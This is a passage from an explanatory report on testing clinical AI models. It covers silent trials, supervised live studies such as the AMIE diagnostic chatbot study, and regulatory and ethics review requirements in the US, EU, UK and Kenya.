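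In the kidney study, the model's AUC fell from 0.90 on stored images to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys. The model classed practically all of them as obstructed, when only 136 were. Kwong and colleagues noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. Most of the problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, which looked different even after the same cropping and adjustment. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The failure harmed no one, because no doctor had seen the predictions.

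A model can perform well overall but poorly in one group of patients. Kwong and colleagues broke down the final model's results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code. In every group, it detected more than 90% of obstructed kidneys and correctly ruled out obstruction in more than half of the others. They conclude that every group would benefit from the model. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody had yet used the model to treat a child.

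Subgroup checks also need a lot of patients. If a model detects 90% of 136 obstructed kidneys, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 94%. If it detects 18 of the 20 obstructed kidneys in a subgroup, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the model could perform much worse in that subgroup than the 90% result suggests.

Finally, the team decides whether the model is good enough to go further, ideally against a standard it set beforehand. The kidney clinicians wanted a cut-off that would catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because they considered a missed obstruction particularly harmful. That target would have been useless as a pass mark on its own, because the broken model caught all 136 obstructed kidneys by flagging nearly everything. A pass mark therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, and probably one on breakdowns.

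### What published silent trials leave out

Most published silent trials are much less thorough than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026) searched three databases for trials published between 2015 and 2025, and 75 of 891 articles qualified. The great majority reported AUC or similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the model's output against what was clinically true of the patients at the site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The papers also included relatively little about how people would interact with the tool or about involving patients and staff in the test.

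The missing clinical check matters because an AUC is reliable only if the outcomes used to calculate it are accurate. Hospital staff often fail to record acute kidney injury, for instance, so a silent trial that treated recorded diagnoses as the truth would count many correct warnings as false alarms.

Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials relied on measures with no clinical use and others reported the bare minimum. Some hospitals may have checked more than they published. The published trials probably also overrepresent good models, because a hospital that drops a bad one has little reason to publish the trial. In the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa McCradden, who led the work on the three-stage framework, calls the Toronto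 hospital's silent trial the "algorithm graveyard".

McCradden is trying to supply the missing guidance through CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials. According to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), the project is collecting lessons from the literature and interviews, surveying experts to reach a consensus on practical guidance, and preparing material for hospitals, developers and patients. Its steering group had 30 members in early 2025. The group prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants the test to cover costs, legal questions and the tool's future users as well as the model's accuracy.

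McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, give practical reasons for this wider test. While a model runs silently, a hospital can also choose the risk thresholds for its alerts, check data security and work out where the tool fits into the working day. In February 2026, there were still no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

### What stays hidden until clinicians act

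Even a thorough silent trial does not test how the model affects the people who would use it. The hypothetical radiotherapy model would have passed, because its forecasts were correct as long as every patient had radiotherapy, and the extra deaths began only when doctors acted on those forecasts.

The hidden alerts in the Yale trial's usual-care group were close to a silent trial. They could show that the alert was firing correctly, but they could not have warned of the extra deaths among patients whose doctors saw it.

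In Kenya, a silent run at full load might have exposed the delays in Penda's advice, but only live use could show that clinicians would ignore many of the red alerts.

### A first live study with a doctor watching

A small live study, with someone ready to intervene, is a cautious way to see how people react. The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline exists for studies of this kind. For some tools, such a study is also the first realistic test. A chatbot that interviews patients cannot have a proper silent trial, because it needs patients to answer its questions. Google had tested its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), on actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its first use with real patients, at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center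 in Boston between April and November 2025.

The study had no control group. Adults with an urgent care appointment typed their symptoms into AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked questions, then gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote each patient's management plan, covering tests, treatment and follow-up. The researchers hid this plan from both patient and doctor, so they could test it without it influencing care.

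One of seven supervising physicians watched each conversation through a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- a potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

After each conversation the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers also paused recruitment after a pilot with ten patients, so that hospital staff could read the transcripts and check that the supervision worked. They saw no need to change the protocol.

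Of 114 patients who started the conversation, 100 completed it, and the supervisors did not stop any conversations. They spoke up three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that conversations with AMIE before urgent care visits are "safe and feasible" in a clinic like theirs. The study supports feasibility better than safety. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, where a mistake would matter most, but the count of stops does not include them. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the study also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. None of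 the participants needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise a patient who did.

After 50 conversations AMIE had become slow, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google language model it ran on, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality. But each version had only about 50 conversations, so the true rate of stops for either one could be as high as about 6%.

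AMIE's diagnoses were fairly accurate. Eight weeks later, reviewers established a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 cases, among the first three suggestions in 73 and at the top in 55. Physicians who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The comparison favoured the doctors, because they could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many had also read AMIE's transcript.

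The study also provided early evidence of how clinicians respond to the model, which a silent trial could not have done. In 44 completed surveys, the clinician had read AMIE's material before the visit. Clinicians thought the material had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25 of these, and rated it somewhat harmful in one. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the changes were good for patients.

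Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. Before the results came out, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced that Google would run a randomised trial across the United States with the health care company Included Health, subject to ethics approval. Google has since launched the trial. Its organisers will have to work out whether a physician can still watch every conversation in a trial that size.

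### Whether to make silent trials mandatory

McCradden told Adelaide University that she would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. The kidney model supports her position. It performed excellently on stored images but failed completely on new ones because of a file format. If the team had gone straight to a randomised trial, doctors would have received worthless predictions about sick infants, and the trial would probably not have shown whether a working model helps.

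A universal rule would have drawbacks, however. The Toronto intensive care plan takes six months, on top of the time needed to connect the model to the monitors. According to Kwong and colleagues, a hospital needs enough suitable patients, staff with AI expertise and somewhere to store the data. Many small hospitals have none of these. If the model works, delay also keeps it from patients it could have helped.

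Trials of clinical AI are already rare. HealthDay (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, which found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness and 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial. Another compulsory step could make trials rarer still, especially if hospitals could still buy the same tools and use them untested. McCradden's proposal partly addresses this problem because it would apply to adoption generally as well as to research.

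A pass mark based on accuracy would let the radiotherapy model through, and it could also block a useful one. Suppose a model catches half of the patients who are about to develop a complication, and staff currently catch none of them in time. If the alert prompts a cheap, harmless treatment that works, half of those patients could benefit, but a hospital that required the model to catch 90% would reject it.

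For a low-risk tool, it may make more sense to go straight to a trial and collect the silent data there. The Yale trial and Penda's earlier study both did this by recording hidden alerts in their control groups. This adds no time, but it doesn't protect the first patients whose clinicians see the output, so it suits only tools whose mistakes are unlikely to do much harm. It is difficult to decide which tools those are, as the Yale alert showed, and a silent trial would not have made that decision easier.

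Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* that ethics review should match a project's maturity and its likely effect on people, partly to avoid needless delay. They do not argue for skipping silent trials, but the amount of silent testing could be matched to the project in the same way. A fixed rule applied to routine blood results, like the Yale alert, needs little more than a check that it fires when it should. A model that has learnt from images or monitor signals needs at least a short silent run at each new hospital, because nobody can predict from its past accuracy whether something as ordinary as a file format will break it.

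## When the law treats the model as an investigational device

A trial team may need permission from a medical device regulator before a model can influence care, even if the model has been thoroughly tested and the trial has ethics approval. The team has to work out whether the software is legally a device, whether the trial counts as an investigation of it, and how much harm the software could do. The answers vary between countries, and some tools that could seriously harm patients fall outside device law.

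Suppose an American hospital has built a model that reads ward patients' records, alerts the doctor when sepsis is likely and names an antibiotic to start. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delayed treatment can kill. The hospital wants to randomly assign some wards to use the model and others to go without it.

### Which software counts as a device in the United States

American law defines a device by its intended use, so software meant to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a device. In 2016, however, Congress excluded some decision support. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list four conditions that a software function must meet to qualify:

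- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals or patterns from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation and so avoid relying primarily on the software.

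Guidance that the FDA reissued on 29 January 2026 explains how the agency applies these conditions. It is not binding, but it indicates which software the agency intends to regulate. For instance, the FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device.

The FDA wants developers to explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and on what data, so that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The software should also show which facts about the patient it used and which were missing. For urgent decisions, no explanation is enough, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion, which grows when people are in a hurry.

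The exclusion covers only advice to professionals, so it would not cover the list of possible diagnoses that a chatbot such as AMIE gives patients.

### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

The 2022 guidance ruled out software that produced a risk score. The FDA removed that language in 2026, according to *FDA loosens the reins*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The agency also relaxed its treatment of software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. As Faruq and Deoras explain, such software still fails the condition on recommendations. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software legally remains a device, and the agency could reverse this policy without new legislation.

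*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, and calls this unusual for revisions of this size. Much of the old approach survives, though, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Urgency still matters a great deal. The FDA will leave alone a model that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

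Urgency is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do. The hypothetical radiotherapy model caused extra deaths, though nobody would need its six-month forecast in a hurry. The FDA could well leave it alone, since one of the agency's own examples of software it will leave alone predicts deaths 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA's conditions concern a model's inputs and whether a doctor can check its reasoning. If doctors entered the tumour's growth rate from a radiologist's report, the radiotherapy model would analyse no images, and its forecasts would be correct and easy to check.

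### The sepsis model as a device

The sepsis model is an easier case, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician. The agency assesses each function of a product separately, so the antibiotic advice needs its own analysis. Another FDA example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. The hospital's model does not qualify for the same leniency, because it advises on an emergency and so fails the condition on review as well as the one on recommendations.

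| Version of the model | Would the FDA regulate it as a device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts the doctor to likely sepsis | Yes | It gives a specific, urgent warning |
| Names an antibiotic to start immediately | Yes | The doctor has too little time to check the advice |
| Also analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Yes | Repeated readings form a pattern |
| Lists guideline antibiotics for a stable patient's next routine review | Probably not | The doctor has several options and time to check them |

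Other tools are harder to classify. The Yale alert compared creatinine results taken up to a week apart. The FDA treats software that analyses a series of results for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, as a device because it analyses a pattern. But the FDA does not treat software as a device if it interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel, a standard set of blood tests that includes creatinine, and suggests several options for fluids. A team planning an alert like Yale's today could find support for either classification and would do well to ask the agency.

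### Whether the trial needs the FDA's permission

If the software is a device, the relevant rules are in part 812 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The online text, eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, defines an investigation as research involving one or more people to determine whether a device is safe or effective. A randomised trial of the sepsis model meets this definition, and patients on the control wards count as subjects too. An investigational device exemption (IDE) lets a sponsor supply a device for such research without the approval required to sell it.

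Some studies are exempt from most of part 812. One exemption covers non-invasive tests of diagnostic devices, if nobody uses the result as a diagnosis without confirming it by an established method. A silent trial of the sepsis alert would probably qualify, because the doctors never see the output. The live trial probably would not, because doctors might start antibiotics before a laboratory result confirmed an infection. Another exemption covers many devices the FDA has already cleared, if researchers use them for the cleared purpose, but it does not cover a hospital's own new model.

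Under part 812, a device poses a significant risk if it could seriously endanger a subject's health, safety or welfare. The definition specifically mentions devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, but these must also have the potential for serious risk. The FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006) advises sponsors and review boards to judge the device's proposed use in the study, not the device alone.

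The sponsor first assesses whether the risk is significant. If it believes the risk is nonsignificant, it briefly explains why to the institutional review board (IRB), which decides whether it agrees. The FDA can overrule both the sponsor and the board.

| | Nonsignificant risk | Significant risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the trial | The IRB | The IRB and the FDA |
| Application to the FDA | None | Full IDE application |
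| Earliest start | Once the IRB approves | Once the IRB approves, and either the FDA approves or 30 days pass without an objection |
| Duties during the trial | Labelling, consent under FDA rules, monitoring, certain records and reports | The full requirements of part 812 |

Nonsignificant risk is different from minimal risk, which can allow a waiver of consent. The two judgements come from different rules, and UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* warns that a minimal-risk study may still involve an investigational device. A board that has found a trial to be of minimal risk must therefore still consider the device rules.

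The sepsis model poses a significant risk on any cautious reading, so the hospital should apply for an IDE. A false alarm could expose a patient to an unnecessary drug and a severe allergic reaction, and a missing alert could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have acted. The hospital could argue that the risk is nonsignificant because doctors make the final decision and will keep looking for sepsis themselves, but this argument is weak. The model counts as a device partly because doctors won't have time to check its advice, so the hospital can hardly rely on them to catch its mistakes.

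### What an IDE application adds

The application has to include a report of all previous clinical, animal and laboratory testing, and any unpublished findings, favourable or not, that the sponsor has or could reasonably obtain. Part 812 does not specifically require a silent trial, but a sponsor that had run one would have to disclose a bad result. If the sepsis model had failed as badly as the Toronto kidney model did at first, the sponsor would have to tell the FDA before any patient was at risk. In a nonsignificant-risk trial, the FDA receives no such report in advance, and the IRB may see little more than what the sponsor chooses to provide.

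The sponsor must also analyse the added risks to subjects, explain how it will reduce them, and describe the device and every change it expects to make during the trial. The FDA can refuse permission if it has reason to believe that the risks outweigh the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge the study would produce, that the study is unsound, or that the device does not work. During the trial, nobody acting for the sponsor may promote the device or present it as safe or effective.

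These rules give patients an outside check on the evidence, but following them takes time and expertise. A company with a regulatory department can provide these more easily than a hospital testing its own software.

### Language models remain unsettled

A hospital repeating the Kenyan trial in the United States would find less guidance. The FDA exempts some software that suggests possible diagnoses from device regulation, provided a clinician can review the basis for the suggestions. A developer that builds on another company's language model may struggle to meet that condition, because it may be unable to describe the data behind the model. A tool that flags critical mistakes during a consultation may also fall outside the exemption if its advice counts as urgent.

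In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper ranks risk by how far a tool directs or takes action, and by what could happen if its output is wrong. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper sets no policy and does not settle which tools are devices. Comments closed on 19 October.

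The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, none of which appears to use generative AI. MedTech Dive also reported after the August paper that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A team testing a language model therefore has no established product to follow and, if the model counts as a device, cannot use the exemption for cleared products.

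### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers more decision support than American law does. Its definition of a device includes software that a manufacturer intends for prediction or prognosis, and it has no exclusion for advice that a clinician can check. The software that lists antibiotics for a stable patient is probably unregulated in the United States, but it would probably be a device in the EU if it tailored the list to that patient. A tool like Penda's would very likely be a device too, even though the general-purpose model it uses is not sold for medicine.

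Software that informs treatment decisions is usually in class IIa, which is moderate risk. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A cautious sponsor would put the sepsis model in class III.

Article 62 of the MDR governs investigations that manufacturers use to show that a device performs as intended, benefits patients and is safe enough to be sold. The sponsor must apply to the national authority and get an ethics review. For non-invasive software in class IIa or IIb, the trial can normally start once the authority confirms the application is complete, unless national law is stricter or the ethics committee objects. For class III software, the sponsor must wait for authorisation. The authority has 45 days to decide after confirming the application is complete, and can take 20 more to consult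 experts.

Researchers who do not plan to sell the software may instead fall under Article 82. It applies fewer protections and lets each country add its own, so two hospitals running the same academic trial in different countries may face different procedures.

The AI Act, a separate EU law, has two exemptions for research. The first covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A hospital that hopes to keep its sepsis model after the trial would have trouble showing that research was the sole purpose. The second covers research and testing before a system is sold or put into use, but expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. A live trial may therefore not be exempt, even though work on stored records is.

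Article 60 of the Act allows real-world testing under an approved plan, with informed consent and normally for no more than six months. It originally covered a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, and left existing law to govern the testing of medical devices and other regulated products. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make real-world testing more widely available. A sponsor should check the amended article, but would still have to comply with the MDR if it used that route.

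The amendments became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. They postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices (MedTech Europe, *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, 2026). MedTech Europe, an industry body, had asked for the delay but did not get separate treatment for medical technology, which remains subject to both laws.

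A trial that finishes before August 2028 will therefore deal mainly with the MDR. The overlap may not last, because the Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

### Notice and approval in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, a manufacturer must notify the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) at least 60 days before starting a clinical investigation of a device that lacks the marking required for sale. The same applies if the trial will test a marked device for a new purpose. The trial can go ahead if the MHRA does not object. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

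The research also needs a favourable opinion from an ethics committee and, in the National Health Service in England or Wales, approval from the national research authorities. Neither replaces MHRA review. However, a hospital generally doesn't need to notify the MHRA if it tests its own software only on its own patients and doesn't plan to supply it to anyone else. The sepsis model could then reach patients without MHRA review, although it would be just as dangerous as a commercial product.

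### No device review in Kenya

Kenya's device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that Penda's tool was outside its remit, so Agweyu and colleagues did not file an equivalent of an IDE application. The decision concerned the regulator's powers and gave no assurance that the tool was safe.

Other bodies oversaw the trial, but no device regulator examined the earlier test results, the choice of language model or the plans for handling a new version. The ethics committee and the sponsor had to review these instead, and an ethics committee may have nobody who can judge software.

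The results might still support an application in the United States despite the lack of a device review. The FDA can accept foreign trials that meet recognised standards of good clinical practice, which include independent ethics review and, normally, documented informed consent. The randomised trial had both. Penda's earlier study might have more trouble qualifying because it relied on the clinics' general consent form. Any applicant would also have to explain how the tool used in Kenya differed from the one it wanted to sell.

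### Live use without a control group

Regulators can also let an unvalidated model treat patients outside a trial. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported on a state-approved pilot in Utah in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample, so the AI prescribes autonomously after the first 100 patients. Utah can relax its own prescribing rules, but it can't waive federal device law.

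The early stages can show how often a physician disagrees with the AI, and they limit the damage from common mistakes. Even if the physician finds no dangerous prescriptions, the true rate of such prescriptions could still be as high as about 3% after 100 patients and about 0.6% after 500. From the 101st patient to the 500th, the review can find a bad prescription only after the AI has issued it. The later samples may miss unsuitable prescriptions altogether. If 1% of prescriptions were unsuitable, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

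None of these checks can show whether patients do better than they would with a doctor. Acne often improves or worsens without treatment, and people who choose an AI service may differ from those who book an appointment. The physician may also miss a wrong diagnosis if the record contains only what the AI collected.

The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot, announced in December 2025, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. It covers digital devices for chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, musculoskeletal pain and depression, in a Medicare programme that links payment to patients' results. The FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including those for marketing authorisation and IDEs, while the manufacturer collects and reports data from routine use. A company can therefore supply an unauthorised device to patients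 without the IDE that a hospital might need to compare the same device with ordinary care in a trial.

TEMPO can produce useful information about malfunctions, how long patients keep using a device and how many reach a target such as a lower blood pressure. But improvement over time is weak evidence that the device works, because people often join a programme when their blood pressure is unusually high, and their next readings tend to be lower whatever they do. Data on many thousands of patients would give a more precise estimate of the average fall but would not show how much of it the device caused.

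Neither pilot rules out a proper comparison. If more patients apply than a service can take, a lottery for the available places would create a control group without reducing the number of people treated.

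## Ethics review: who is a research subject and what counts as research

A lottery for places in a pilot like Utah's would create a control group, but it could also turn the pilot into research on people, which normally needs an ethics committee's approval. The committee first decides whether a project is research. If it is, the committee considers whether it is fair to assign patients' care by chance, whom the researchers must protect, and whether some groups of patients would bear more of the risk. Clinical AI complicates these decisions because decision support reaches patients through their clinicians, and because a hospital can often start using it without outside approval.

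### Research or quality improvement

In the United States, the federal regulations that protect people in research, known as the Common Rule, define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Ethics committees usually take this to mean knowledge that is useful beyond the institution that produced it.

| What the hospital does with the sepsis model | Is it research? |
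|---|---|
| Switches it on for every ward and counts the alerts | No |
| Switches it on for every ward and compares its own death rates before and after | Probably not |
| Chooses at random which wards get it first, to decide whether to keep it | Unclear, because the method is a trial's but the purpose is local |
| Assigns wards at random to find out whether such models save lives | Yes |

It was unclear whether Penda's first study counted as research, because Penda randomised its clinicians but treated the project as quality improvement. Patients had to consent to research only in the later trial, although the care offered had hardly changed.

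The American definition depends on a project's purpose, not its risk. Suppose 10,000 patients a year pass through the wards where the sepsis model could run. The hospital can use the model on all 10,000 without research ethics review, but needs approval to use it on 5,000 and compare them with the rest. Wilson made the same complaint about kidney-injury alerts, and it also applies outside software. *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* cites a commentator who found it ironic that doctors can give unvalidated treatments without the informed consent that research requires.

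A hospital that changes its care is supposed to be acting for its current patients. A researcher also wants an answer, and may have to keep some patients in the worse arm long enough to get one. This difference is a reason to review research more strictly, but it justifies leaving a hospital's change unreviewed only if the hospital has good grounds for thinking the change will help. The hospital has few such grounds when the model is unvalidated, so the difference does not justify rolling the model out without review.

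Calling a project "quality improvement" does not remove every obligation. The FDA's device rules apply to any investigation of whether a device is safe or effective, including one that a hospital runs only for its own benefit. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, though many institutions apply it to all their studies. A company that uses its own money to test software that device law does not cover may therefore need no ethics review under federal law, but medical journals usually expect one before they publish a trial.

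### What hospitals check on their own

Many hospitals test the models they deploy. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024. The figures below cover those hospitals.

| | Checked at least some models | Checked all or most models | Did not know |
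|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The last column is striking because the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. About half of hospitals responded, and Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to account for differences between respondents and non-respondents. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models locally.

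Hospitals evaluated their models somewhat more in 2024 than in 2023, but the rise from 61% to 82% for accuracy is mainly a change in what was counted. The 61% comes from an earlier analysis of the 2023 survey. University of Minnesota reported from that analysis that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, and MedTech Dive specified that these were checks on local data. For the same year, Chang and colleagues give 80% and 73%. The lower figures probably count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, for which Chang and colleagues give 63% and 44%.

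None of these checks measures whether patients do better. Two thirds of the hospitals had a committee or task force for predictive AI, and these groups might ask about outcomes. But they work for the hospital, while an IRB must include at least one member with no other connection to the institution.

### Whether the uncertainty justifies randomising

Equipoise can exist even when some doctors are already convinced. *Evidence-based uncertainty* distinguishes the uncertainty of individual clinicians, who often have a favourite treatment, from that of the medical community, which is what matters for equipoise. A trial of the sepsis model is therefore not unethical just because one doctor is convinced that the model works or another is convinced that it is useless.

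Some models have beaten doctors at reading medical images, but Genin and Grote argue that this does not show the models are better for patients. If it did, a trial would be wrong because the control group would receive inferior care. The doctors in these comparisons often see only the image, without the patient's account or medical record, and the typical study compared the software with just four experts. A model's advantage can also disappear in practice. One system for diagnosing childhood cataracts did well on stored images but was less accurate than senior consultants in a randomised trial. Even when a model is more accurate than doctors, it may not help patients, as cancer screening shows.

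Genin and Grote's argument works best when a model's accuracy is well established but its effect is not. Experts can then agree on how well it predicts and still disagree about whether anyone should use it. But uncertainty about the average effect is not always enough to justify a trial. Under London's (2017) principle, researchers must not knowingly give anyone an option "known or credibly believed to be worse" than another available one. The radiotherapy model would fail this test if doctors already suspected that fast-growing tumours respond to treatment, since the model's rule would withhold treatment from patients with those tumours. A committee could miss this problem if it asked only whether the model was accurate or whether its overall effect was uncertain. It also needs to know what doctors will do for a patient with each possible result.

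In other trials, the AI's accuracy and the treatment are both well established, so little uncertainty may remain. Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 investigators for *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, including six from ACCESS, a trial of autonomous AI that screens young people for eye damage from diabetes. ACCESS compared an AI exam at the diabetes clinic with referral to an eye-care professional. Few experts could have doubted that more patients would complete an exam at the clinic than one that required another appointment. It was much less certain whether patients with a positive result would then see a specialist, and that uncertainty better justifies the trial.

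According to *A defense of surgical procedures regulation*, equipoise requires enough preliminary evidence of safety and efficacy as well as real uncertainty. A team that is uncertain only because it hasn't studied its model lacks that evidence. A silent trial at the hospital would supply some of it.

The Yale researchers' plan to test their second alert in non-teaching hospitals was a borderline case. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the extra deaths there in the first trial were due to chance, so equipoise probably still held. London's principle might still have ruled out enrolling patients there, depending on how much evidence makes a suspicion credible. For cancer trials where equipoise is in doubt, *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* recommends that researchers say so openly and apply other ethical tests. One sensible test is whether the design limits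 the harm if the suspicion is right, as the Yale plan to enrol patients at the teaching hospitals first would have done.

### Patients, clinicians or both

Under the Common Rule, a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains or uses their identifiable private information. Patients in both arms of a typical decision support trial qualify because the researchers study their records, even though only the clinician sees the software.

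Clinicians usually count as research subjects too, because the researchers decide which clinicians get the software and then analyse their diagnoses and prescriptions. The device rules define a subject more narrowly, as someone on whom the device is used or who serves as a control, which fits patients much better than clinicians. A committee could therefore have to treat clinicians as subjects under one set of rules but not the other.

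The risks to clinicians are mostly professional. In Kenya, reviewers judged only a minority of clinicians' responses to red-alert advice to be clinically justified. An employer could use such a record against an individual clinician, and a patient's lawyer might ask why a doctor ignored a warning. Clinicians are also hard to anonymise in small trials. Five of the seven completed trials that Genin and Grote discuss had between four and eight clinicians, few enough that colleagues could probably guess who had the worst results.

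Employees may also find it hard to refuse a study that their employer supports. Some of Penda's clinicians did not join the Kenyan trial, so taking part was not a condition of working there. A committee can ask researchers not to share individual employees' results with managers, and to have someone other than a manager invite staff to join.

Clinicians who know that a trial is comparing them with software may work harder than usual. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who died trying to outperform a steam drill. If clinicians in the control group do this, the software looks less useful than it is. One trial of software that finds growths in the bowel tried to prevent the effect by giving some doctors a sham system, so that doctors could not tell whether the software helping them was real. A sham system can make a trial more reliable,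 but it misleads the doctors, and a committee should consider that separately.

It can also be unclear whether a study that uses only anonymous data has any human subjects. Under the Common Rule, this depends on whether a researcher could readily identify the people in the data. Kelly FitzGerald, an IRB chair at the review company WCG, warns in Kusterbeck (2024), *Ethical Considerations for Validating AI Tools in Clinical Trials*, that AI may combine scattered details and identify people whose data had seemed anonymous. This matters particularly for language models, because a clinician's free-text notes can make an unusual patient recognisable even without a name.

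### Who bears the risk of errors

A model may make more errors for patients unlike those it was trained on. Suppose the sepsis model misses 10 of every 100 cases in one group and 30 of every 100 in another. Lowering the alert threshold for the second group would catch more of its cases, but would also lead to more false alarms and unnecessary antibiotics in that group.

A model can be less accurate for one group of patients without making anyone worse off. If staff previously caught half the cases in each group and continue to look just as carefully, both groups could benefit, though unequally. But if staff become less careful when there is no alert, they may miss cases in the group with lower accuracy that they would have caught before. A committee therefore needs to know how clinicians will behave when there is no alert, as well as the model's accuracy in each group.

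Researchers disagree about what makes a sample fair. One of the investigators interviewed by Youssef and colleagues wanted recruitment to reflect the general public. Alaa Youssef, who led the study, told Kusterbeck that the sample should represent the place where the tool will be used. Youssef's view seems better, because a tool meant for a poor rural district could do well in a nationally representative sample and still fail in that district. Another investigator said that models trained on images from very expensive cameras are unsuited to cities in poorer countries.

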